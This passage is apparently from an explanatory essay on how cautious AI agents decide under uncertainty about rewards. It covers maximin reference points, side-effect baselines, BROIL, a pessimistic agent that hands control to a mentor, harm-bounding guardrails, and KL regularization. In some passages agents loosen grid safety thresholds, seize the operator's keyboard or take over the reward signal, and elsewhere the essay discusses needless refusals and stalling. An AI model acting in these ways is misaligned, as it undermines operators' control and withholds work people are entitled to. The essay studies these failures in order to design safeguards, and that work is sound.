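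Using different base models should help with some of this. In an ensemble that included both Llama and Gemma, the members would at least score freedom and love differently. But Afrin and Shihab cite evidence that large models from different families often fail on the same items, and they prove that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. If all five members give lists an extra 2 points, the scores are the same whether lists really are 2 points better or all five members are wrong by 2.

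An outside measure of quality has to break the tie. A single stronger judge isn't enough, because random error in its scores looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can distinguish these kinds of error if the measures' own errors are independent. They recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a language model kept out of the ensemble. For code, the verifier can be a program that runs it, but it is much harder to say what could verify an answer about a situation nobody has faced.

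## When standing still is not safe

When reward models disagree about an answer and nobody can check it, caution seems the obvious response. Caution was simple in the lava bet because going round was worth exactly 0 under every hypothesis, and the robot only had to consider how badly crossing might turn out. Many decisions have no option whose value is the same under every hypothesis.

A robot can act or wait, and two reward functions fit everything it knows. Under the first, acting is worth 5 and waiting is worth −3. Under the second, acting is worth −1 and waiting is worth 1. A robot using maximin chooses the option with the better worst case, so it acts, because the worst case is −1 for acting and −3 for waiting.

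If both options are now scored relative to waiting, acting scores 8 under the first reward function and −2 under the second, while waiting scores 0 under both. The worst case for acting is now −2, so the robot waits. Only the zero point has changed, and the robot's beliefs and the better option under each reward function are the same as before.

### Why maximin needs a zero and expected reward does not

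In the appendix to their paper on inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that rewards are relative, so a cautious planner needs something to compare them with. With a reference point, the planner chooses the trajectory ξ that maximizes

min over i of (wᵢ · φ(ξ) − cᵢ)

where wᵢ is the i-th sampled weight vector and cᵢ is the value of the reference point under it. A planner that maximizes expected reward can ignore the cᵢ, because their average lowers the score of every trajectory by the same amount. If the first reward function in the example has probability p, acting beats waiting by 10p − 2 on average, wherever the zero is. Under maximin, the cᵢ can change which reward function is the worst one for a given option, and that can change the choice.

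The evidence can't determine the zero point either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to each feature throughout the training map leaves the posterior unchanged. A planner without a deliberately chosen reference point will therefore use whatever zero the engineer's encoding contains.

For example, if every cell is either dirt or lava, one feature is enough to tell them apart. Most engineers would see no difference between setting it to 1 for lava and setting it to 1 for dirt. Suppose lava could be anything from 10 worse than dirt to 10 better. If the feature is 1 for lava and 0 for dirt, dirt is worth 0 in every sample and lava could be worth −10, so the robot steps on the dirt. If the encoding is reversed, lava is worth 0 in every sample and dirt could be worth −10, so the robot steps on the lava.

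### Three candidates

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- **The initial state.** The planner gives the robot's starting state the same value under every sampled reward function. If the samples disagree strongly about everything else, the robot tries to stay where it is.
- **Training averages.** The planner gives the value 0 to the average feature counts that Alice's proxy produced on the training map. If in doubt, the robot tries to reproduce the mixture of terrain it would have crossed in training.
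- **Other trajectories.** The planner sets cᵢ to the logarithm of the sum (strictly, the integral) of exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)) over all trajectories. A route then scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under every sampled reward function.

The last of these is close to minimax regret, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed version of the maximum. In the act-or-wait example, it gives a reference value of about 5.0 under the first reward function and 1.1 under the second. Minimax regret is maximin with the best available option as the reference point.

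| Reference point | Acting (first, second) | Waiting (first, second) | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, −1 | −3, 1 | Act |
| Waiting | 8, −2 | 0, 0 | Wait |
| Acting | 0, 0 | −8, 2 | Act |
| Best available option | 0, −2 | −8, 0 | Act |
| All options (smoothed) | 0.0, −2.1 | −8.0, −0.1 | Act |

The second and third rows show a general pattern. Whichever option is the reference wins unless another option is better under every reward function, so choosing a reference point means choosing a default.

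In a preliminary comparison on the two simpler Lavaland tasks, training averages did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps resembled the training map. The test maps had a new kind of cell, but Rob could usually still find a route like the ones available in training. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

That caution seems justified, because training averages reflect behavior that may not suit a new environment. For example, a car's test drives might have averaged 110 km/h on dry roads. If its sampled reward functions disagreed about the value of speed, the car would treat slowing down on ice as riskier than staying at 110 km/h.

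### No harmless default

In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) contrast a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. They want the car to treat the object as a hazard and slow down or change lanes safely. If the robot stopped, the worst result would probably be a dirty carpet, but a car that stops abruptly on a highway may be hit from behind.

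It isn't clear what doing nothing would mean for the car. It could hold the wheel and pedals where they are, which would take it off the road on a bend, or release them, which is little safer. The same problem arises when a system that controls a pat's drug infusion during an operation gets a reading it has never seen. Leaving the pump alone and switching it off could both count as doing nothing, and either could kill the patient. A maximin planner departs from its reference point only if the alternative is better under every hypothesis, so by default it will keep the drug running if the reference point is the current infusion rate and stop it if the reference point is a stopped pump.

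When one line on a power grid fails, its current shifts to neighboring lines and may overload them. The operator can disconnect a district, which is certain to cause a small blackout, or wait and risk a blackout across the whole region. The agent that maintains a utility's software could be idle on an ordinary day without harming anyone, but only because other people and machines were running the grid.

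Standing still is much safer for a system that works beside people than for one that has taken over their job. In the grid world from Marklund and colleagues' definition of catastrophe, the deployed agent's actions alone determine how the world changes. An agent that always chose the action "stay" would preserve the starting state but end the improvement that people would have made without it. The value would fall from 7.8 to 4.1, which is catastrophic to degree 0.47 by their measure. In their Minecraft example, a human player keeps building alongside the agent, so an idle agent would do little harm.

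### Compared with what would have happened

Researchers who study side effects have also had to choose a zero point, which they call a baseline. Their methods penalize a robot for changing the world more than its task requires, and the baseline is the state of the world they measure changes from. Of the three usual baselines, the second and third each fix a fault in the one before.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the robot began. It requires no predictions, but it penalizes the robot for every change, whoever caused it. People use more electricity in the evening, so an agent running the power grid could reduce its penalty by cutting them off. In Shah and colleagues' tests, the robot that broke a moving toy train had this kind of penalty.

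The inaction baseline is the world as it would be by now if the robot had never done anything. Evening demand would have risen anyway, so the grid agent no longer has a reason to prevent it. But this baseline causes trouble when the robot's task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt is about to fall off the end. The robot earns 10 for lifting it off, and loses 4 if the final state of the vase differs from the baseline. Without the robot the vase would have broken, so the robot gets 6 if it rescues the vase and leaves it intact, but 10 if it rescues the vase and then smashes it. A grid agent with this baseline might similarly stop a blackout and then cause one.

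The stepwise inaction baseline is reset at every step to what would happen if the robot did nothing from then on. The rescue still incurs a penalty of 4, because without it the vase would fall. But after the rescue, the vase is safe even if the robot does nothing, so smashing it would incur another penalty of 4 and leave the robot with 2.

The stepwise baseline has its own faults. If the robot opens the front door to fetch a parcel, the open door becomes part of the new baseline, and the robot has no reason to close it. The inaction baseline would penalize leaving the door open, so switching to the stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo bad effects along with good ones. The stepwise baseline can also miss delayed effects. A robot that puts a heater next to a curtain has changed very little one step later, so the method has to simulate far enough ahead to predict a fire.

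Neither version of inaction works for the car on a bend. If doing nothing leads off the road, staying on the road counts as a large effect, and the penalty discourages steering. An engineer could replace inaction with a more sensible fallback, such as keeping to the lane and braking gently. That would help in most traffic, but she would write it with particular situations in mind, which is why Alice's reward left out lava.

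### What caution costs

Even where standing still is harmless, it can mean missing something good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, such as a giant pot of gold. Suppose an unfamiliar object is worth 100 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01, and walking past it is worth 0. Picking it up is worth about 99 on average. But if Rob draws 300 samples, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them values the object at −1, and then Rob walks past. The researchers expect progress to come from having the robot use its uncertainty to ask the designer further questions.

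The problem is worse in new surroundings, where almost everything is unfamiliar and a planner of this kind may refuse nearly every option. Brown and colleagues warn that a planner that considers only unlikely disasters can behave absurdly even in dangerous settings, like a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. They cite a 2018 news report about a Waymo car that had trouble merging. Refusing to merge is not obviously the safe choice for the passenger or the drivers queuing behind.

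### Trading the average against the worst cases

Brown and colleagues' method, Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning (BROIL), lets the designer choose how much weight to give the bad cases. It looks for the policy with the highest

λ × (expected value) + (1 − λ) × (average value in the worst cases)

The conditional value at risk is the average reward over a fixed share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5% by probability. The weight λ balances expected reward against this average. At λ = 1 the robot maximizes expected reward and ignores its uncertainty, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases.

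In the lava bet, where crossing gains 2 or loses 8, counting the worst 5% as the bad cases gives these results:

| Chance that the ground is harmful | Expected value of crossing | Average of the worst 5% | Robot crosses if λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9 | 0 | above 0 |
| 4% | 1.6 | −6 | above 0.79 |
| 10% | 1.0 | −8 | above 0.89 |
| 30% | −1.0 | −8 | never |

Ordinary value at risk measures only the cutoff for the worst 5%. In the second row, that value is +2, because a 4% chance of harm falls entirely below the cutoff. Averaging everything below the cutoff takes that harm into account and makes the planning problem much easier to solve. BROIL samples reward functions and turns the problem into a linear program. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

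BROIL also improves on maximin because the designer sets the share explicitly, and a larger sample makes the estimate more accurate instead of making Rob more cautious. But it still depends on the prior in the first column of the table. If the designer's prior gives lava a 1% chance of being harmful, almost no setting of λ will keep Rob out of it.

### A machine that needs repair

In one of Brown and colleagues' two experiments, doing nothing is the risky choice. A factory's machines pass through four stages of aging, and at each stage an agent can replace parts or leave the machine alone. Replacing parts is expensive. Doing nothing is cheap on average but occasionally costs a great deal, and the possible losses grow as the machine ages. The agent has no demonstrations to learn from, only a prior over the costs. The researchers drew 2,000 samples from this prior and counted the worst 1% as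 the bad cases.

At λ = 1, the agent never replaced anything. At λ = 0, it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. At intermediate values of λ, the agent could improve its worst cases considerably for a small loss in expected value. Caution led to more intervention in this experiment because the prior assigned the rare large losses to inaction.

The other experiment was closer to Lavaland. An agent watched a demonstration that covered only part of a grid of white and red cells, and it didn't know the reward for each color. The demonstrator seemed to prefer white cells and to want to reach the exit. From the upper right of the grid, which the demonstration didn't cover, the shortest way out went through red.

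Brown and colleagues measured performance in two ways, as the plain value of a policy and as how much better or worse the policy did than the demonstrator. Both measures treated the worst 5% as the bad cases. At λ = 0, the agent that used plain value took a shortcut through a red cell, since white cells probably had a high cost too and the longer route crossed more of them. The agent that compared itself with the demonstrator avoided red cells. The demonstrator had walked only on white cells, so crossing red ones could make the agent do much worse than the demonstrator. The agents had the same posterior and were equally cautious, so the difference in behavior came from their reference points.

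As λ rose, the second agent became more willing to take the shortcut. Its policy changed at λ values of about 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. At λ = 1 the two agents behaved identically, as the argument about expected reward predicts.

BROIL beat two older methods in this grid, one that ignores risk and one that plans for the worst reward function. The second method kept off the red cells, but it also tried to match the demonstrator's feature counts exactly. This made its movements so random that it didn't always reach the exit quickly. Brown and colleagues scored all the methods against the agent's own posterior because they did not want to assume a particular true reward. That is reasonable for comparing planners, but it gave BROIL an advantage, since BROIL optimizes a score based on that same posterior. The experiment can't show how the agent would do if the posterior left out the true reward. Brown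 and colleagues say that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety, because it protects only against the uncertainty the agent has.

The examples of the car and the vacuuming robot suggest that the designer should set λ according to what is at stake. That works when the stakes stay roughly constant. But a vacuuming robot with a relaxed setting may one day reach the top of a staircase with someone standing below, where the setting the designer chose for floor patterns would still apply.

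### Rules for refusing and stopping

Developers of language models make similar choices when they decide how a model should behave if it is unsure whether to help. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. Its overriding objective is that people keep meaningful control over AI (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Under the draft, models must not help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out offensive cyber operations or try to evade human oversight. Microsoft was not yet using the code in training, but planned to revise it after a public consultation and use the new version to guide development from 2027.

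Prohibitions like these make refusal the reference point. A model can always comply with them by refusing, so they never conflict with one another, and the model doesn't have to estimate how much good it might do by breaking one. That seems right for weapons that could kill thousands of people, because a user who gets no answer can usually try something else, but nobody can take back a working recipe for a nerve agent.

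Refusing is not always safe, because unnecessary refusals can harm people. Someone who asks which of two medicines she can safely take together may be worse off with no answer than with a careful one. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a page about one of the company's models, describes both unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal as defects that the company treats in the same reinforcement learning process.

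The two positions are compatible, because a designer can firmly prohibit a few extreme harms and use a trade-off for everything else. The designer still has to put numbers on that trade-off. If the model loses 1 point in training for an unnecessary refusal and 99 for unsafe compliance, the best policy is to refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. If it loses only 9 points for unsafe compliance, the threshold is 10%. The model can learn the chance of harm from experience for familiar kinds of request, but for an unprecedented one its estimate depends on its prior, as the robot's did for lava.

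Refusing is also easier to defend at the start of a task than in the middle. A chatbot that declines to answer leaves the user roughly where she was, but an agent that stops partway through moving a company's records to a new database may already have deleted half of the old ones. A rule that agents should stop when in doubt therefore also has to cover the state they leave things in. The agent could copy and check every record before it deletes any, so that it can stop at any point without losing data. The equivalent is to keep a path to the shoulder open for the car and an anesthetist within reach for the infusion system. Such precautions slow the agent even when nothing goes wrong, but they make stopping a default that is close to harmless.

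## A pessimistic agent that asks a mentor

When an anesthetist is within reach of the infusion pump, the system can hand over control instead of acting or stopping. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent built around this option. The agent plans for the worst case among the most plausible explanations of its world, and sometimes lets a mentor act in its place. The mentor can be a person or a program that the designers already trust.

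Rob was unsure which reward Alice had in mind, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and is unsure how the world produces it. Its hypotheses are world-models, programs that predict the next observation and reward from the whole history and the latest action. For this agent, being unsure about lava means being unsure what reward will follow a step onto it.

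### Which world-models count

At each step the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until their combined weight exceeds a number β. It then chooses the policy π that maximizes

min over ν in M_β of V_ν(π)

where M_β is the set of models it kept and V_ν(π) is the expected future reward of π if model ν is right. (Later rewards count for less, and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.)

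Suppose an agent has three models and can take a familiar route or an untried shortcut:

| Model | Weight | Value of familiar route | Value of shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only C predicts a disaster. At β = 0.8, A and B together have enough weight, so the agent ignores C and takes the shortcut, whose worst case is then 0.7. At β = 0.95, the agent has to include C, which lowers the shortcut's worst case to 0, so the agent keeps to the familiar route.

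If the three models agree about everything except the shortcut, and nobody has tried it, their relative weights are still those of the prior. If the prior had given C a weight of 0.04 and the rest to A and B, the agent would have taken the shortcut even at β = 0.95. Or suppose ten models split C's weight equally, and each predicts a disaster from a different action. At β = 0.95 the agent keeps six of them and ignores the other four. So the prior still determines which hazards the agent takes into account, though the designer at least sets the cutoff explicitly, as in BROIL.

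### When the mentor takes over

A pessimist never tries the shortcut, so it never finds out whether C is right. The mentor does the exploring instead. At each step the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behavior from its posteriors, and calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world. It also draws a positive random number Z, for instance between 0 and 2. If Y is the agent's own worst-case value, it hands control to the mentor when X > Y + Z or Y = 0.

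In the example at β = 0.95, Y is 0.5. Suppose the agent is sure the mentor would take the shortcut. If it draws A, X is 0.8, and Z is small enough for it to ask 15% of the time. If it draws B, it asks 10% of the time, and if it draws C, it doesn't ask. Overall, it asks on 12% of steps. If the mentor takes the shortcut and nothing bad happens, C is refuted and the agent can use the shortcut itself. If the mentor keeps avoiding the shortcut, the agent learns this and stops expecting to gain anything by asking.

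Cohen and Hutter prove three results. Write μ for the true world, θₜ for the probability of handing over at step t, and w for prior weight:

- **Performance:** lim inf (V_μ(agent) − V_μ(mentor)) ≥ 0. In the long run, the agent's own policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's.
- **Independence:** θₜ → 0. Requests for help become rare.
- **Precedent:** for an event E, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)).

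The first two hold with probability 1. In the third, c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event.

### Why nobody has to define "bad"

The third result covers any event that a program of limited complexity can recognize from the agent's history and latest action. The designers don't have to know which of these events are harmful, and the proof explains why:

1. For each such event E, the set of hypotheses contains a model μ_E that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever.
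2. As long as E has not happened, μ_E and the true model make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. That ratio is c_E.
3. The true model is unlikely to lose much weight. The chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of its prior weight is at most 1%, and μ_E falls only in proportion.
4. If 1 − β is smaller than the weight of μ_E, the agent must include μ_E in its worst case. Causing E then has a value of 0, so the agent does something else, or calls the mentor if every option is worth 0.

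Rob had no evidence about lava, so the prior could treat it as harmless. The pessimistic agent's prior includes a prediction that each unprecedented event will lead to disaster, and the agent likewise has no evidence to refute these predictions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that this approach relies on uncertainty that even an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power must keep.

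Since c_E is w(μ_E) / w(μ), the denominator in the third result is w(μ_E), the prior weight of the doom model. If that weight is 0.1, β = 0.95 guarantees only a 50% chance that the agent never causes the event, and β = 0.999 guarantees 99%. If the weight is one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period under the mentor's control would raise the weight of the true model before the agent starts to act. That helps, but c_E stays the same, because the two models agree about everything the mentor does short of E. Designers can build this agent without describing the harm they fear, but to choose β they need some idea of how much weight the prior gives to the corresponding doom model, which is hard to estimate for a harm nobody has thought of.

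### What else the rule forbids

The doom models apply equally to a first blackout and a first antibiotic, so an agent with β close enough to 1 would cause neither unless the mentor did so first. Cohen and Hutter still expect it to outperform a human mentor at many tasks, because people often overlook patterns in their surroundings that are 99% likely to be real. The agent can exploit such a pattern only if the result is not a new kind of event.

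*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) reaches similar guarantees with a simpler agent. The agent maximizes ordinary expected reward, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, although real rewards never fall below 0. Once it is used to rewards near the top of its range, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value drops to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −999 forever is enough to trigger this. The agent also hands control to the mentor at random to explore, with a probability of 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000.

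With a universal simplicity prior over world-models, the agent never triggers an event before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and C is a constant. If the event takes 20 more bits to describe, this guarantee requires an L about a million times larger. The bound on how far the agent falls short of its best mentor contains terms proportional to (L + 1)², so those terms grow about a trillionfold.

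An unimportant event still counts as novel if it has a short description. For example, if L is large enough, the agent will call a mentor at the millionth step. These interruptions are limited in number and probably do little harm. A much more serious drawback is that the agent gives up every useful result that no mentor has achieved. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge this and suggest using more adventurous mentors whose safety has been formally verified.

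### The four assumptions

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. This assumption is mild if the hypotheses include every computable world, as their theory allows, but then no real computer could run the calculation. They offer the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. A computer could handle a short list of models, but the list might omit the truth, as Arbital's list of paperclips and staples did, or the doom models on which the safety proof depends.

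The event must also show up in the agent's history. If a robot's sensors register lava as dirt, no program can determine from the robot's history that it has entered lava, so no doom model corresponds to that event.

The agent has to observe its reward, and in the true world the reward must stay above some positive number, so that 0 can stand for disaster. The reward may still be a poor measure of what people want. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent in Oxford whose reward is a number an operator types at a keyboard. In one model of the world, reward depends on whatever is typed, and in another it depends on the operators' satisfaction. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimist that keeps both models expects little reward from seizing it, because the second model predicts low reward when the operators are displeased. Cohen and Hutter call this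 argument informal and don't claim to have settled the matter.

This protection lasts only until the event first occurs. Suppose the reward comes from Alice's formula, which ignores lava, and the mentor once crosses some by accident. The reward continues as before, which refutes the model in which lava ends all reward. The agent is then free to cross lava.

The mentor has to be competent in the new situation, and quick enough for a task like highway driving. She has an advantage over a supervisor who must spot trouble and intervene, because she only needs to have a safe action available and doesn't have to recognize every dangerous plan. But she takes over in circumstances that the agent has helped to create. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to favor heads, whatever the value of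 β, so a statistician watching the choices will eventually be 99% sure that they don't come from a fair coin. That would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. The precedent result implies that, when β is high enough, the agent is unlikely to make the choice that brings the statistician to 99%, so the mentor must usually make it, with a fair toss. In the same way, an engineer who takes over a power grid in a state she has never seen could cause a blackout with an action that had always been safe before.

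### Asking whenever a situation looks unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use a prior over worlds. In its model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these chances. A 99.9% chance at every step gives only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, so a low average error is not enough.

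The paper first proves a negative result. Suppose the possible situations fall into many groups, and the mentor's answer in one group reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks must guess in most groups, and in the worst case its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1, even though the mentor would never cause one. This independence between groups is close to the independence that made Marklund and colleagues' information bound so large.

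The positive result needs two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known family that standard methods could learn if mistakes were harmless. And the loss from copying what the mentor did in a similar situation, instead of asking again, must be at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The agent follows its learned policy when the mentor has approved the same action in a similar situation, and otherwise asks. As the run gets longer, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks go to zero.

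How long is long enough depends on n, the number of measurements that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the share of steps with a question is T^(−1/(4n + 2)) after T steps:

| Measurements | After a million steps | After a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |
| 50 | 93% | 87% |

With the 50 sensor readings that Rob had in the harder Lavaland tests, the guarantee would allow almost constant supervision. In practice, an agent might need less supervision if its situations vary in only a few ways that matter.

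The measure of distance plays the prior's role, since it determines which situations the agent treats as alike. A follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, gives the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to place them far apart. A robot that perceives lava as dirt sees no distance between the two, so it doesn't ask its mentor about the lava.

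The follow-up also guarantees high reward, including in worlds where some mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the agent cannot know which is which. The follow-up's guarantee compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so ruin counts against the agent. Cohen and Hutter's performance result compares the two from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent that has already ruined everything can still meet that standard, because the mentor could do no better from there, so Cohen and Hutter have to rely on their safety result for protection against ruin.

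Mentors are expensive, and some tasks have no mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) instead lets the agent abstain when an input is too far from familiar ones. This suits systems that can abstain without causing harm, which the car on the bend cannot do.

### Questions for the designer

An agent can also ask about rewards in advance instead of asking for help on the spot. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has Alice choose repeatedly from small sets of reward functions and, like inverse reward design, treats each choice as evidence about what she wants. In the paper's example, Alice wants software to buy her plane tickets. She adjusts its reward until it picks a $7 nonstop flight, without noticing that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. Ordinary inverse reward design learns only that she likes the $7 flight best. The active version offers her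 two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She would want neither flight, but her choice of the second reward function shows that she minds flying overnight.

The method picks the question whose answer should be most informative about the true reward. If Alice is equally likely to mind overnight flights or not, asking her whether she does yields one bit of information when she always answers accurately, and 0.53 bits when she answers wrongly 10% of the time.

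Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers on flight shopping and on a grid world with 20 objects. After as few as five questions, asking the designers to choose from small sets of options, even random ones, led to better behavior in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Selecting questions for how informative they were expected to be improved the results substantially, and the method often identified the true reward. The simulated designers made errors exactly as the method assumed, so real people would probably be harder to learn from.

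The questions concern behavior in one training environment. Overnight flights were available there, although the software hadn't picked one. Alice's map had no lava, so a question about lava would provide no information, and the method would have no basis for selecting it.

The batch version, *risk averse batch active inverse reward design*, addresses this by collecting environments that the agent meets in use. It asks the designer the same question about every environment in a batch, takes a separate answer for each, and carries the updated beliefs into the next batch. In grid-world tests it learned the reward more accurately and efficiently than the earlier method and adapted quickly to new features. The agent may still meet lava before anyone has answered a question about it. Until then it plans either for the worst case or for the average reward minus a penalty for variance, and both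 depend on the prior for lava. But the agent has to rely on that prior for safety for only one batch, rather than indefinitely.

### Putting a limit on the chance of harm

Another program could check an agent's plans and block the dangerous ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask when we can be sure that such a guardrail does not underestimate the danger. Their rule resembles Cohen and Hutter's. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Its estimate of the danger is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps.

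With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the shares are 1, 0.33 and 0.1. The guardrail excludes the third theory at α = 0.2 and includes it at α = 0.05. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never too low for any action at any time. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.005 if the true theory's prior is 0.1, and below one in 20 million if its prior is one in a million.

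Another result covers independent samples from a fixed source, where the true theory eventually dominates and the guardrail can rely on a single cautious theory. This result requires every theory to predict different data, so it doesn't apply to two theories that disagree only about lava if the data contain no lava.

In their experiment, an agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps and tried to earn high rewards, but a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion. At low α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died and earned little. At α close to 1, it rejected almost nothing, and the agent often died. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over all theories, and sometimes did worse. Even a guardrail given the true theory let many agents die when it allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of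 harm, because 25 actions in a row that each carry a 10% chance would kill the agent 93% of the time.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems, because a safe action may be harmful according to some simple theory that fits all the data. They suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior as one remedy.

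## Staying close to human behavior in situations humans never faced

When no mentor is on hand, an agent can still draw on what people did in the past. Developers first train a model to imitate people, which is roughly what a language model does when it learns to predict human text. Then they train it to earn reward, but penalize it for straying from the imitator. This method, KL regularization, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence that appeared in the power-grid bound. In the form given in *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021), leaving aside the discounting of later rewards, the agent maximizes

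expected reward − α × KL(agent ‖ base policy)

The base policy is the imitator, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for an action to the base policy's, averaged over the actions the agent takes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If an agent always takes an action that the base policy takes one time in 1,000, the divergence is 6.9 nats. If the base policy never takes that action, the divergence is infinite.

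This infinite penalty is why the method seems to protect against a wrong reward. Suppose the software agent at the electricity utility would get more reward by loosening safety thresholds, which human operators never do. If the base policy matched the operators exactly, no reward could outweigh the penalty. The penalty also limits how hard the agent optimizes the reward, which can make even a poor proxy useful.

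Other measures of distance don't have this property. Suppose the designers let the agent shift up to 5% of its probability away from what operators do and onto any other actions. It would put the whole 5% on the actions with the highest reward, even if operators never take them.

### The imitator is not the people

In practice the base policy is only a model of the operators. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this undermines the protection. Training an imitator makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small, so the imitator gives enough probability to what people do. It can still give some probability to things they never do.

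Suppose operators never loosen a threshold, but the imitator and the agent each do so with 1% probability. The divergence is then only 0.01 nats from operators to imitator and 0 from agent to imitator, but it is infinite from agent to operators.

A careful imitator has good reason to leave that 1%, because in a new situation it has no data on what people would do and can't rule out much. An agent trained for reward can then seek out whichever of the remaining possibilities yields the most reward.

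Suppose the load on the grid has never passed 50 gigawatts. One hypothesis is that operators never loosen thresholds. Another is that they loosen all of them, but only once the load passes 50 gigawatts. Both fit the logs perfectly, however long the logs are, so the prior alone determines their relative weights. If the second takes 20 more bits to write down, a simplicity prior makes it about a million times less likely.

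When the load passes 50 gigawatts, the agent can loosen a threshold for a penalty of about 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. The penalty applies only once, because the first loosened threshold refutes the hypothesis that operators never do this, and the imitator then predicts more loosening. Resetting the thresholds to a particular list of 1,000 numbers would incur a far larger penalty, because that behavior takes many more bits to describe. A simplicity prior therefore constrains simple actions the least.

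### Little constraint in novel situations

Theorem 1 in the paper makes this argument general. The imitator is an ideal Bayesian with a universal simplicity prior over every computable way of acting. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let v be any value below the best the agent could achieve. Then some policy is worth more than v, and over the rest of the agent's life its divergence from the imitator is less than

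Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d bits

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, U is the utility function the agent maximizes, and ξ is the probability that the agent's Bayesian model gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the fixed parts of the program. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any program among the imitator's hypotheses about people. Write a variant that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it.
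2. The variant is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Until E happens, both programs give the same probability to everything people did. The data can't change the ratio of their weights.
4. Every hypothesis has such a variant, so when E happens the variants together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. All the variants now predict the reward-seeking policy. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of that policy's actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability the policy itself gives it, and the divergence can't exceed Δ bits.

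Cohen and Hutter built their doom models in the same way, but the leftover weight made their planner cautious about new events, whereas here it lets an optimizer exploit them.

The published theorem divides Δ by log 2, but if the logarithm is natural, it should multiply. Δ bits equal Δ × 0.69 nats, and dividing gives Δ × 1.44. The theorem is still true because the printed bound is about twice as large as the proof requires.

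K(U) is tiny for an agent that adds up its rewards. The third term is harder to judge, though v can be adjusted to make the product simpler, perhaps with some loss of value. The bound does not depend on how well the people behaved. The danger arises under the further assumption that near-maximal reward requires something unacceptable, such as taking control of the reward signal away from the agent's operators.

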